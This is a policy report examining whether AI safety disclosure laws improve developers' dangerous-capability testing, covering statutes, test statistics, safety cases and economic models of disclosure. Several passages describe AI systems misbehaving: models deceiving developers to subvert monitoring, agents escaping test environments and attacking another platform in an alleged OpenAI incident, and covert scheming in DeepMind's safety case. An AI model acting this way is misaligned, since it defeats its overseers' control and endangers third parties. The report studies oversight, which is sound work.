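# Does Mandatory Public Safety Reporting Improve Internal Safety Testing?

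## What AI developers must report, and what counts as good testing

AI safety reporting laws require companies that build "frontier" models, the largest and most capable of their time, to describe how they assess the dangers of those models. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has had comparable rules since August 2025. These laws depend on internal safety testing, which consists of the tests and risk assessments that a developer runs or commissions on its own product. People disagree about whether mandatory reporting improves this testing, has no effect on it, or distorts it.

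AI developers report on their own testing, which is a problem because they choose what to look for, how hard to look and when to stop, and then write the account that outsiders use to judge the testing. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told reporters, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," when the governor signed her bill on AI auditors in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

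Defenders of company-led testing answer that few others know how to do it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as a deliberate bargain. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Rules written too early could also lock in bad tests, since models change faster than statutes. Both sides may well be right, because the people best able to test a model can also be those with the most to lose from a bad result.

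### What a dangerous-capability test is

Developers test for many ordinary faults, such as wrong or offensive answers, but the reporting laws focus on a narrower set of risks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

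Testers can't let such events happen, so they use stand-ins. To test whether a model can break into a company's network unaided, a tester decides what level of ability would be concerning, builds a simulated network with planted weaknesses, gives the model a command line and instructions, and runs it many times. The result is a success rate, such as 3 intrusions in 50 attempts, and someone must then judge whether it exceeds the level of concern. For biological weapons, testers more often use questions written by specialists, or trials that compare what novices achieve with the model to what they achieve with an internet search alone. Developers also test their safeguards, usually by having people try to get past them.

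Success in such a test shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Testers use prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. Without it, a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### California's duties

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most duties related to testing apply to large frontier developers. Smaller ones have to publish little more than a model's languages, intended uses and restrictions when they release it but, like the large ones, they must also report incidents.

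Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The ten items it must cover include the thresholds at which the company would treat a model as dangerous, its use of outside assessors, and how test results affect decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It is also legally required to follow the framework.

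A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company may put all this in its system card, the document on abilities, tests and safeguards that most developers already published with their models before the law. It doesn't have to publish test protocols or raw results, and it may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

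Developers put some models to their most consequential use internally, before release. Large developers must send summaries of their risk assessments for this internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must report incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) is right that the law sets a high bar for what counts as an incident, but slightly overstates it. The definition covers deaths, injuries and realised catastrophes, but also a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring,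 if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition may not cover a model that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone.

A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that ran a weak test, believed the reassuring result and published it therefore has a fair defence, unless the attorney general can show that relying on such a test was unreasonable. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class.

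The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative text does not standardise the reports. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only makes developers explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present this as a strength, a flexible framework that companies can fill in as best practices form. It was also a concession made to get the bill passed. The committee's list of late amendments shows that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and took the assessments of internal use out of public view. They also deleted a requirement for annual outside audits.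 An earlier draft had delayed that requirement until 2030, which the committee explained at the time was meant to let an auditing industry grow first.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, all three laws require developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to file catastrophic risk assessments and critical safety incident reports with state officials. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's act lacks the whistleblower protections in the other two. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Only the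 attorney general can sue for the penalties in each state, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

From January 1, 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a requirement that California dropped. An engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version that one chamber had passed, before signature) prohibits financial interests between the auditor and the developer and payment that depends on the findings. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The same text also delays the duty to publish a framework until 2028.

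Under the Illinois act, an auditor checks whether a company complies with the act's framework section, but the company writes the framework itself. A company whose framework calls for a weak test will probably get a clean audit if it runs that test. The law firm Cooley (2026) is therefore a little generous in reading the act as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that the process works. The public will see only a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly gives the state a right to the unredacted report.

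The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models and report serious incidents. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, are presumed to carry this risk. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out detailed commitments that providers can sign up to as a way of showing compliance. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must give a model report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. It must publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code covers how to test in much more detail than the American statutes do. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code calls for testers to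 elicit a model's capabilities as well as a realistic misuser could. It also calls for qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched and found nobody suitable.

### Auditors and pending proposals

As of December 2026 there is no federal counterpart. The Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress had circulated by July, is still a discussion draft. It would have the federal government license independent verifiers and require large developers to hire them. DLA Piper counts the Illinois act as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit, so no American statute obliges a frontier developer to undergo one until 2028.

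California has also begun to regulate AI auditors through SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations" and makes the fact of an audit relevant, though not conclusive, if someone later sues over harm from a model. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. It also bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and excludes anyone who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at the client in the previous 12 months. Neither law requires developers to obtain an audit, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 of September 18 moved the preparations earlier. The state must publish its criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the registry by December 1, according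 to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

The order also convened an expert panel, whose recommendations Newsom released on November 18. They would reverse SB 53's approach by having the state set baseline standards and companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as reported in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel would also cut the reporting window for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations are not law, and legislators could not introduce bills before December 7.

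The table sets out the duties that are now in force or enacted. For Europe it gives the terms of the Code.

| Duty | Public or confidential | Timing | Who decides on the tests | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework | Public | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Company | None |
| California: transparency report | Public, with redactions | Each new or substantially modified model | Company | None |
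| California: internal-use summary | Confidential, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the company's own reasonable schedule | Company | None |
| California: incident report | Confidential, to the same office | 15 days; 24 hours to an authority if life is in imminent danger | Not applicable | None |
| New York (from 2027): framework and transparency report | Public | Framework standing; report at release | Company | None |
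| New York (from 2027): risk assessments and incident reports | To state officials | Incidents within 72 hours | Company | None |
| Illinois (phased in from 2027): framework and transparency report | Public, with redactions | Yearly review; report at release | Company | Yearly check of compliance from 2028 |
| Illinois: internal-use summary and incident report | Confidential, to state officials | Every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours | Company | Internal-use summary within the yearly check |
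| European Union: model report | To the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Before release, with later updates | Company, within criteria in the Code | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

Companies can go beyond these duties. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, voluntarily writes periodic risk reports in which it makes its case for how much risk its models pose and presents its evidence.

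### Five features of a good test

In this report, test quality means how well a test would reveal a danger that exists. Nobody can measure this directly for a danger that has never materialised, but five features are relevant to it, and someone with access to a company's test records could check each one.

Coverage is the range of dangers a company tests for, including the different ways each could arise. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets the limits of that range, but the law doesn't specify what testing within it must cover. One developer can test for cyberattack risk with a single set of puzzles while another uses twenty simulated networks, and both can report that they assessed the risk.

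The effort put into elicitation can also be judged from the tools testers gave the model, the number of prompting methods they tried, and whether they used a version without its trained refusals or trained the model further on the task. The American statutes contain no requirement about elicitation effort.

Good testing also depends on sample size and an honest statement of the uncertainty it leaves. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time, that chance is only 40 percent with ten attempts but above 99 percent with a hundred. Ten failures out of ten are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26 percent. If clumsy prompting lowers the observed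 success rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, even a hundred attempts will miss the ability more than a third of the time. Real attempts at the same task also tend to fail for the same reason, so the formula overstates the chance of detecting the ability. A report that a model "failed the test" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of attempts and the conditions.

A test's independence depends on who chose it, who ran it and who could publish the result. Hiring an outsider does not guarantee independence. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they keep being invited back, CalMatters reported. Illinois bans payment that depends on the findings, but this pressure remains because the developer still picks next year's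 auditor. The November proposal would address it by having officials assign the auditors.

Finally, a test should be able to change a decision. The signs are a threshold set before the results came in, enough time between the test and the launch, and cases where a bad result delayed a release or led the company to add a safeguard. SB 53 comes closest to addressing the substance of testing on this point, because the framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy. However, that description doesn't show that a review has ever changed a decision.

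### Safer outcomes, better reports and better tests

The number of catastrophes cannot show whether the laws work, because catastrophes are rare under good and bad testing alike. If careless testing left a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year and careful testing a 1 percent chance, a year without one would be 98 percent likely under careless testing and 99 percent likely under careful testing. An observer could infer almost nothing from such a year about which kind of testing was in use. Ten years without a catastrophe would have probabilities of about 82 and 90 percent. Smaller accidents are more frequent, but their number also depends on how many people use the models, what the models can do and how good the safeguards are. Accidents can therefore fall without any change in testing, or rise despite better testing because the models have become more capable.

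The published reports are easier to measure, but they mislead in a different way, because a company can lengthen its report by describing tests it was already running. The public then knows more, which is a real gain and SB 53's stated aim (the legislature's declared intent was "to create more transparency"), but the tests have not changed. Documents issued under SB 53 so far are therefore primarily evidence of compliance. They are evidence of testing only where they describe the tests in enough detail for a reader to check the five features.

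Reports can also leave out what testing found, or what went wrong during it. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over a July incident in which AI agents broke out during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, anyone who judged the safety of OpenAI's testing by the public count would have underestimated the number of incidents by a factor of about three.

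Even a completely honest count can mislead, because those who look harder for a problem find more of it and so appear worse. Statisticians call this surveillance bias. A developer that doubles its elicitation effort should expect to find more dangerous abilities in the same model, and its next transparency report will look more alarming than that of a competitor that stopped after ten attempts.

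## How preparing a report can expose gaps in testing

Writing a safety report could improve testing even if nobody outside the company read it. The writer has to collect results from several teams, decide what they show, and explain why they think the model is safe enough to release. Any of these steps can expose a gap in testing. Other benefits depend on the report having readers, or on the company having to write another one later. If writing alone were enough, a confidential memo would work as well as a published report, and companies that already write careful memos would gain little from a new law.

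### Why require a plan instead of a result

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, set out the theory behind laws of this kind. Management-based regulation targets a firm's planning, rather than prescribing its equipment or methods or limiting results such as emissions. The firm must analyse its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, in many cases, keep records to show that it followed the plan. American meat plants, for example, must identify the points in their process where they can prevent contamination, then set and monitor a limit for each, but they choose the points and limits themselves.

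This approach makes the most sense where the regulator can't measure results cheaply and where firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one method to suit them all. Frontier AI arguably meets both conditions, which is largely why Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. California's SB 53 takes this approach by requiring each developer to write and follow its own framework. Coglianese and Lazer also count plain disclosure rules as an "elementary" form of management-based regulation if the rules are meant to make managers more aware of the harm their firm could do.

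Compulsory planning can change what a firm does because firms don't look for every problem worth fixing. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm compares the cost of planning with the payoff it expects from acting on what it finds. In their example, a firm sees a 10 percent chance of finding a change that would save it $1 million, so the expected payoff is $100,000. If planning costs $150,000, the firm won't plan unless the expected penalty for not planning exceeds the $50,000 difference. Once it has planned, it may find the change and make it without further pressure.

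Massachusetts relies on this effect. The state requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less of them, but doesn't require them to carry out the plans or make them public. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, though some might have done so anyway. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) offers stronger evidence because it compares plants under such rules, which only 14 states had adopted, with other plants. Among just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, those under the rules cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. However, these outcomes don't show how thoroughly the plants analysed their hazards.

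AI developers probably have less to gain from looking for problems than chemical plants do. A plant that studies its waste may find a way to save money, while a developer that tests more thoroughly may find a reason to delay a launch. Coglianese and Lazer's model allows for this. The firm in their example would rather not plan if planning also has a 10 percent chance of revealing a $2 million fix that the regulator will enforce. SB 53 requires planning, so a developer that wanted to avoid such a discovery would have to plan badly instead of not planning.

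### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case, the most demanding kind of written justification, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them.

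The claim in a safety case is a statement that someone could dispute, such as "the model cannot complete this dangerous task". The evidence is test results, records and studies. The argument gives the reasons for thinking that the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues find that a published AI example omits it, moving straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The missing argument would need to explain why a model that fails in a simulation would also fail against a real target.

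Many AI safety cases argue that the system is unable to cause the harm, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an "inability" argument. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reported in January 2025 that no frontier company had published a safety case. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model later that year. A company can write the summaries that SB 53 requires without stating any argument.

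A safety case can do less for testing if work on it starts late. Engineers in older industries start the safety case when design begins and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of deployment, and that developers treat a system as safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it. They compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in tests. A team that drafts its safety case in the week before a launch may well notice a missing test but will have little time to run it.

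### An invented example: ten failed attempts

In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to release a model, and an employee has to write the part of the safety case claiming that the model cannot complete a particular dangerous task. The evaluation team tells her that it ran the task ten times and the model failed every time.

She starts by gathering what different teams know. The evaluators have the logs of the ten runs, the engineers who trained the model know which version the company will release, and the product team knows which tools customers will be able to connect to it. Each team could do its job properly without anyone noticing that the evaluators tested a March version, which the engineers then spent April training to write better code. She finds out because her report has to say which version the evidence is about. To discover the mismatch this way, the company only needs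 to prepare the report and give its writer enough authority to get answers. Publishing it adds little, though a legal deadline may make it harder for busy teams to ignore her.

She then asks about the conditions of the test. If nobody can answer, that is a finding too.

| Question | What a blank reveals |
|---|---|
| Which version did the team test? | Nobody has checked that the tested model is the one going out. Later training may have added the ability. |
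| Which tools did the model have? | The model may have failed for lack of a command line or web access that customers will give it. |
| How much elicitation did the team do? | The instructions may have been poor. Nobody knows what a patient user could get out of the model. |
| Were the safeguards on? | The model may have refused the task, which says little about whether it could do it. |
| How many different tasks did the ten runs cover? | They may all be repeats of one task that happens to contain an unusual obstacle. |
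| What result would have delayed the release? | Nobody set a threshold in advance, so the test may have had no bearing on the decision. |

Real reports have similar gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, points out that some give results only for models with their safeguards on. Such results make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

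She also has to explain how ten failures justify the word "cannot". Ten failures leave room for a true success rate as high as 26 percent. This one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the rate *p* at which ten independent runs would all fail only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Someone who made ten attempts with a model that succeeds about 26 percent of the time would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the evidence doesn't support a claim that the model "cannot" do the task.

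A hundred failures in a hundred runs would lower the bound to 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3 percent. Getting it below 1 percent takes 299 runs without a success, and below 0.1 percent about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to standard sets of harmful prompts. A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts could still have a true rate of harmful answers of up to 0.57 percent. A laboratory already has the numbers it needs to report the bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a classic warning in 1983 that zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

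The 26 percent bound is too low if the runs tend to succeed or fail together. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against treating pages from the same statement as independent trials, because software that misreads one page is likely to misread the next. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), which studies text that models have memorised, counts repeated attacks on the same passage together for a similar reason. Suppose the evaluators in the invented case made five attempts at each of two tasks, and attempts at the same task always succeed or fail together. They would have only two independent results, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can do would be 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or about 78 percent.

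The employee can now change the claim to "the model succeeds in fewer than 26 percent of runs under these conditions", or ask for 90 more runs before the launch. Rewording the claim makes the report more honest, but only the extra runs improve the testing. A manager who sees "26 percent" may still decide to pay for the extra runs. An internal document is enough to prompt either response, provided that the writer has to state the reasoning as well as the score.

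### Comparing with earlier reports and with rivals

Suppose that last year's report recorded 3 successes in 100 runs, after two weeks of elicitation and with a full set of tools. This year's result of zero successes in ten runs is weak evidence of progress, because a new model that still succeeded 3 percent of the time would fail all ten runs about 74 percent of the time. Anyone who compares the two reports can see that this year's test was smaller and that the success rate may not have changed. The company can make this comparison privately, but it needs periodic reports that describe the tests in the same terms.

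A company can compare its testing with its rivals' only if they publish theirs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets out where companies' safety policies agree and differ. A testing team could compare competitors' reports in the same way and discover, for instance, that another company gave its model tools the team had never tried. Companies with the weakest tests may not publish voluntarily, so a legal duty to report should make the comparison more complete. But the comparison could also lower standards, because a manager who sees that every other company ran ten attempts may not want to pay for a hundred.

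### Signatures and hostile readers

A named executive who has to sign the report will have to explain it if it proves wrong. That gives them a reason to ask, before signing, how many test runs there were, and they are senior enough to delay a launch if the answer is unsatisfactory. The report need not be public for this to work. In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner must certify each toxics plan, even though the plans are confidential. But signing must carry consequences, and a legal duty provides these more reliably than a company's own policy. SB 53's good-faith exception might lead an executive to question the evaluators closely, or just to get a reassuring memo from them to keep on file. A later section covers experiments on whether people think harder when they expect to have to justify a decision.

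Writers may also check their work more carefully if they expect experts to criticize it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what expert reviewers can find. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The company reasoned that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and sufficiently aware of its own situation. Tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on this safety case for three months.

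The reviewers found that the company's argument never defined "severe harm" and didn't say what would make the argument out of date. It also left unclear whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included the tools and long-term memory that people connect to it. The invented example had much the same gaps. The reviewers also disputed a central premise, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company had cited "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples. They gave counterexamples, including CrowdStrike's faulty software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

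Some of this criticism is weaker than it looks. The reviewers' other main counterexample, a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls below the $1 billion threshold they adopted for severe harm. Both counterexamples were also accidents, while the company's argument was about deliberate and covert action. The complaint about missing definitions is harder to answer, and someone looking for flaws in the draft could have raised it before publication.

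The review shows that outsiders can find gaps, but not that developers test better when they expect outside review. The reviewers couldn't even tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. Writers can also protect themselves from criticism by saying less. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind's document for being unusually explicit about its reasoning, but this also gave them a great deal to criticise. Expert readers need access to the argument and its evidence, which a company can give to auditors or officials without publishing everything. For the prospect of review to improve testing, the company has to know about it in advance, and a legal duty makes that more certain.

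### A record that makes weakening visible

A developer that reported "100 runs, with tools" last year will have to explain the change if it reports "10 runs, without tools" this year. Knowing this may discourage it from cutting the testing. SB 53 makes a similar expectation formal by requiring large developers to publicly justify changes to their frameworks.

Outsiders can track such changes with little effort. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that stores successive versions of company documents, logged an edit on September 9, 2026 to the web page for OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and classed it as formatting only. OpenAI published the framework in May to explain how its practices match the requirements of California and the European Union, and says in it that it expects to revise the document as its processes and legal duties change. Anyone can compare the stored versions to check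 whether a revision weakens OpenAI's earlier commitments.

But if a framework commits a company only to "appropriate evaluations", the company can cut its runs from 100 to 10 without changing the text. Companies also choose which commitments to put in the document that binds them. OpenAI (2026) says that its separate Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of its safety work, includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If a practice appears only in internal documents, a company could drop it without justifying the change publicly. Exposing such changes requires a stronger law than the other possible benefits of reporting do. The law must require periodic, specific reports, ensure that someone outside the company keeps them, and prevent the company from ending publication when the record becomes awkward.

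### Filling in the template

The main reason to doubt that preparing a report exposes gaps in testing is that people can fill in a template without thinking. The employee in the invented example could copy last year's paragraph, change the model's name and write that "testing did not identify the capability". Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms a conclusion already reached. Accident inquiries have criticized real safety cases for the same problem.

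Standard forms can make it easier to complete a report without checking the information in it. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes standardised evaluation reports that are easy to write, with annotated templates and possibly tools that draft entries from technical documentation for the author to review. That would save time and make reports easier to compare. However, the employee discovered the outdated version because she had to ask another team about it. Software that copied the version number from the evaluators' notes would have completed the entry without revealing the problem.

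Food regulation shows that incomplete analysis can be common even under a strong mandate. Coglianese and Lazer report that when the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 had not completed their hazard analysis. Inspectors were always on site, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. The 47 plants were less than 1 percent of the total and may not have been typical. After the rules took effect, Salmonella in the department's own samples also fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Meat may therefore have become safer even though many plans were incomplete, so incomplete plans are weak evidence that a planning rule has failed.

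Filling in a template most undermines the benefit of stating the inference, because staff can use a stock sentence in place of reasoning. It also removes the benefit of an executive's signature if the executive sees a complete form and asks nothing further. The benefit of gathering evidence from different teams partly survives. A form that requires an exact version number may still send someone to another office, while a box for confirming that the company "tested the model appropriately" will not.

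Even when a company fills in its reports by rote, readers can still compare them, and a template may help. If every report has to give the number of runs, the tools and the hours of elicitation, a critic can spot a weak test whether or not the person who filled in the form learned anything. The prospect of hostile readers and the record of past reports also still put much of the same pressure on the company, as long as the entries are true and specific. Vague wording removes that pressure because it gives critics little to attack and hides any weakening from one report to the next. False or selective entries are harder to catch. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms gain little by listing hazards that an inspector would never have found alone, and an AI developer knows far more about its model than any outsider does. Coglianese and Crum therefore conclude that AI rules of this kind need audits,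 by officials or third parties, to stop companies from merely "going through the motions".

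## Economic models of whether firms test less when they must disclose

A company that must publish its test results has a reason to run fewer tests. Preparing a report may show an executive that a test is missing, but the test could produce a result the company would rather not publish. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for firms whose customers bear the product's risk. In their models, a firm must disclose what it knows but has no duty to test. SB 53 is close to this, because a large developer must summarise the assessments it carried out but mostly decides which ones to carry out.

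### Paying to learn about a product's dangers

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, consider a firm whose product may harm its buyers. The firm and its buyers know how likely each level of harm *h* is, but not the actual level. The firm can pay a cost *k* to learn *h* exactly and prove it to buyers. This cost differs between firms, and buyers can't see whether a firm has tested. They buy the product if it is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect. At this stage the firm has no legal liability for the harm.

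Under a disclosure duty, a firm that tests must publish the result. Buyers therefore take silence to mean that the firm hasn't tested, and expect the average harm, E[*h*]. If π(*h*) is the profit a firm makes when buyers expect harm *h*, a test is worth

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

to the firm. This is positive, even though bad results must come out, because a firm that knows the harm can set a better price. It tests if *k* is no higher than this value.

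Without a duty to disclose, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Buyers know this, so they expect more than the average harm from a silent firm, but they don't assume the worst because the firm may not have tested. Testing is worth more to the firm than it would be under mandatory disclosure, because a bad result does less damage when the firm can hide it, and because a firm that hasn't tested loses sales when buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result.

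Firms can hide bad test results only because some silent firms really don't know the quality of their products. *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982) illustrates this with used cars. If buyers know that every dealer knows the quality of its cars, dealers with above-average cars will disclose it. That lowers the average among the silent dealers, so the best of those disclose too, and so on until only the worst cars remain. If some dealers' tests are inconclusive, however, a dealer with a bad car can claim that its own test was inconclusive.

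### A worked example

Suppose buyers' values for a product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the product costs nothing to make, and *h* is 0 or 0.6 with equal chance. A firm charging a price *p* sells to a share 1 − *p* − *h* of buyers. Its profit, *p*(1 − *p* − *h*), is highest when *p* = (1 − *h*)/2, so π(*h*) = ((1 − *h*)/2)².

Suppose also that half the firms test when disclosure is voluntary, and that half of those get a bad result and hide it. The silent firms are then the half that didn't test and the quarter that hid a bad result, so buyers expect a harm of (2/3 × 0.3) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 0.4 from a silent firm.

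| | Duty to disclose | Free to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a good result (*h* = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Profit after a bad result (*h* = 0.6) | 0.04 | 0.09, by staying silent |
| Average profit with a test | 0.145 | 0.17 |
| Profit without a test | 0.1225 | 0.09 |
| Value of the test | 0.0225 | 0.08 |

The disclosure duty leads firms to stop testing if their testing costs lie between 0.0225 and 0.08. The number of firms affected depends on how costs are distributed. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.16, the duty reduces the share of firms that test from half, as assumed, to 14 percent.

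Even so, the duty leaves people better off in this example, because buyers learn the bad results as well as the good ones and some of the lost testing wasn't worth its cost. Profits plus buyers' gains, minus harm and testing costs, come to about 0.187 per firm under the duty and 0.175 without it. By Polinsky and Shavell's formula, information about *h* is worth 0.045 to society, twice what a firm gains from it under the duty. The duty therefore stops firms with testing costs between 0.0225 and 0.045 from testing when they should, but it also stops firms with costs between 0.045 and 0.08, whose tests cost more than they are worth to society.

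In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose test results can raise or lower welfare. In one of their examples, testing costs half the firms 0.2 and the rest 1. A test is worth 0.175 to a firm under the duty and 0.218 without it, so the duty ends all testing, and welfare falls from 0.163 to 0.15. In another example, testing costs are the same but the product is less dangerous. The same firms test with or without the duty, and the duty raises welfare from 0.7 to 0.79. The duty never increases testing in the model, and it reduces testing only if some firms' testing costs fall between a test's value with the duty and its value without it. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition for when the duty does more good than harm.

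### Strict liability and compulsory tests

The result changes under strict liability, where the firm must pay for any harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't care how dangerous the product is, so publishing test results neither helps nor hurts the firm. Polinsky and Shavell find that the firm then tests the same amount under both disclosure rules. It still has a reason to test, because it must pay for the harm and needs to know its costs to set a price.

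A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product, doesn't have this effect. Firms in the model take enough care to avoid liability, so buyers bear the harm and the duty to disclose still discourages testing.

The other exception is when the government can require the testing itself. Polinsky and Shavell write that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should also make them disclose it, since disclosure could no longer discourage testing. They doubt that regulators know enough to exercise that control. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last.

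### Whether the lost testing matters

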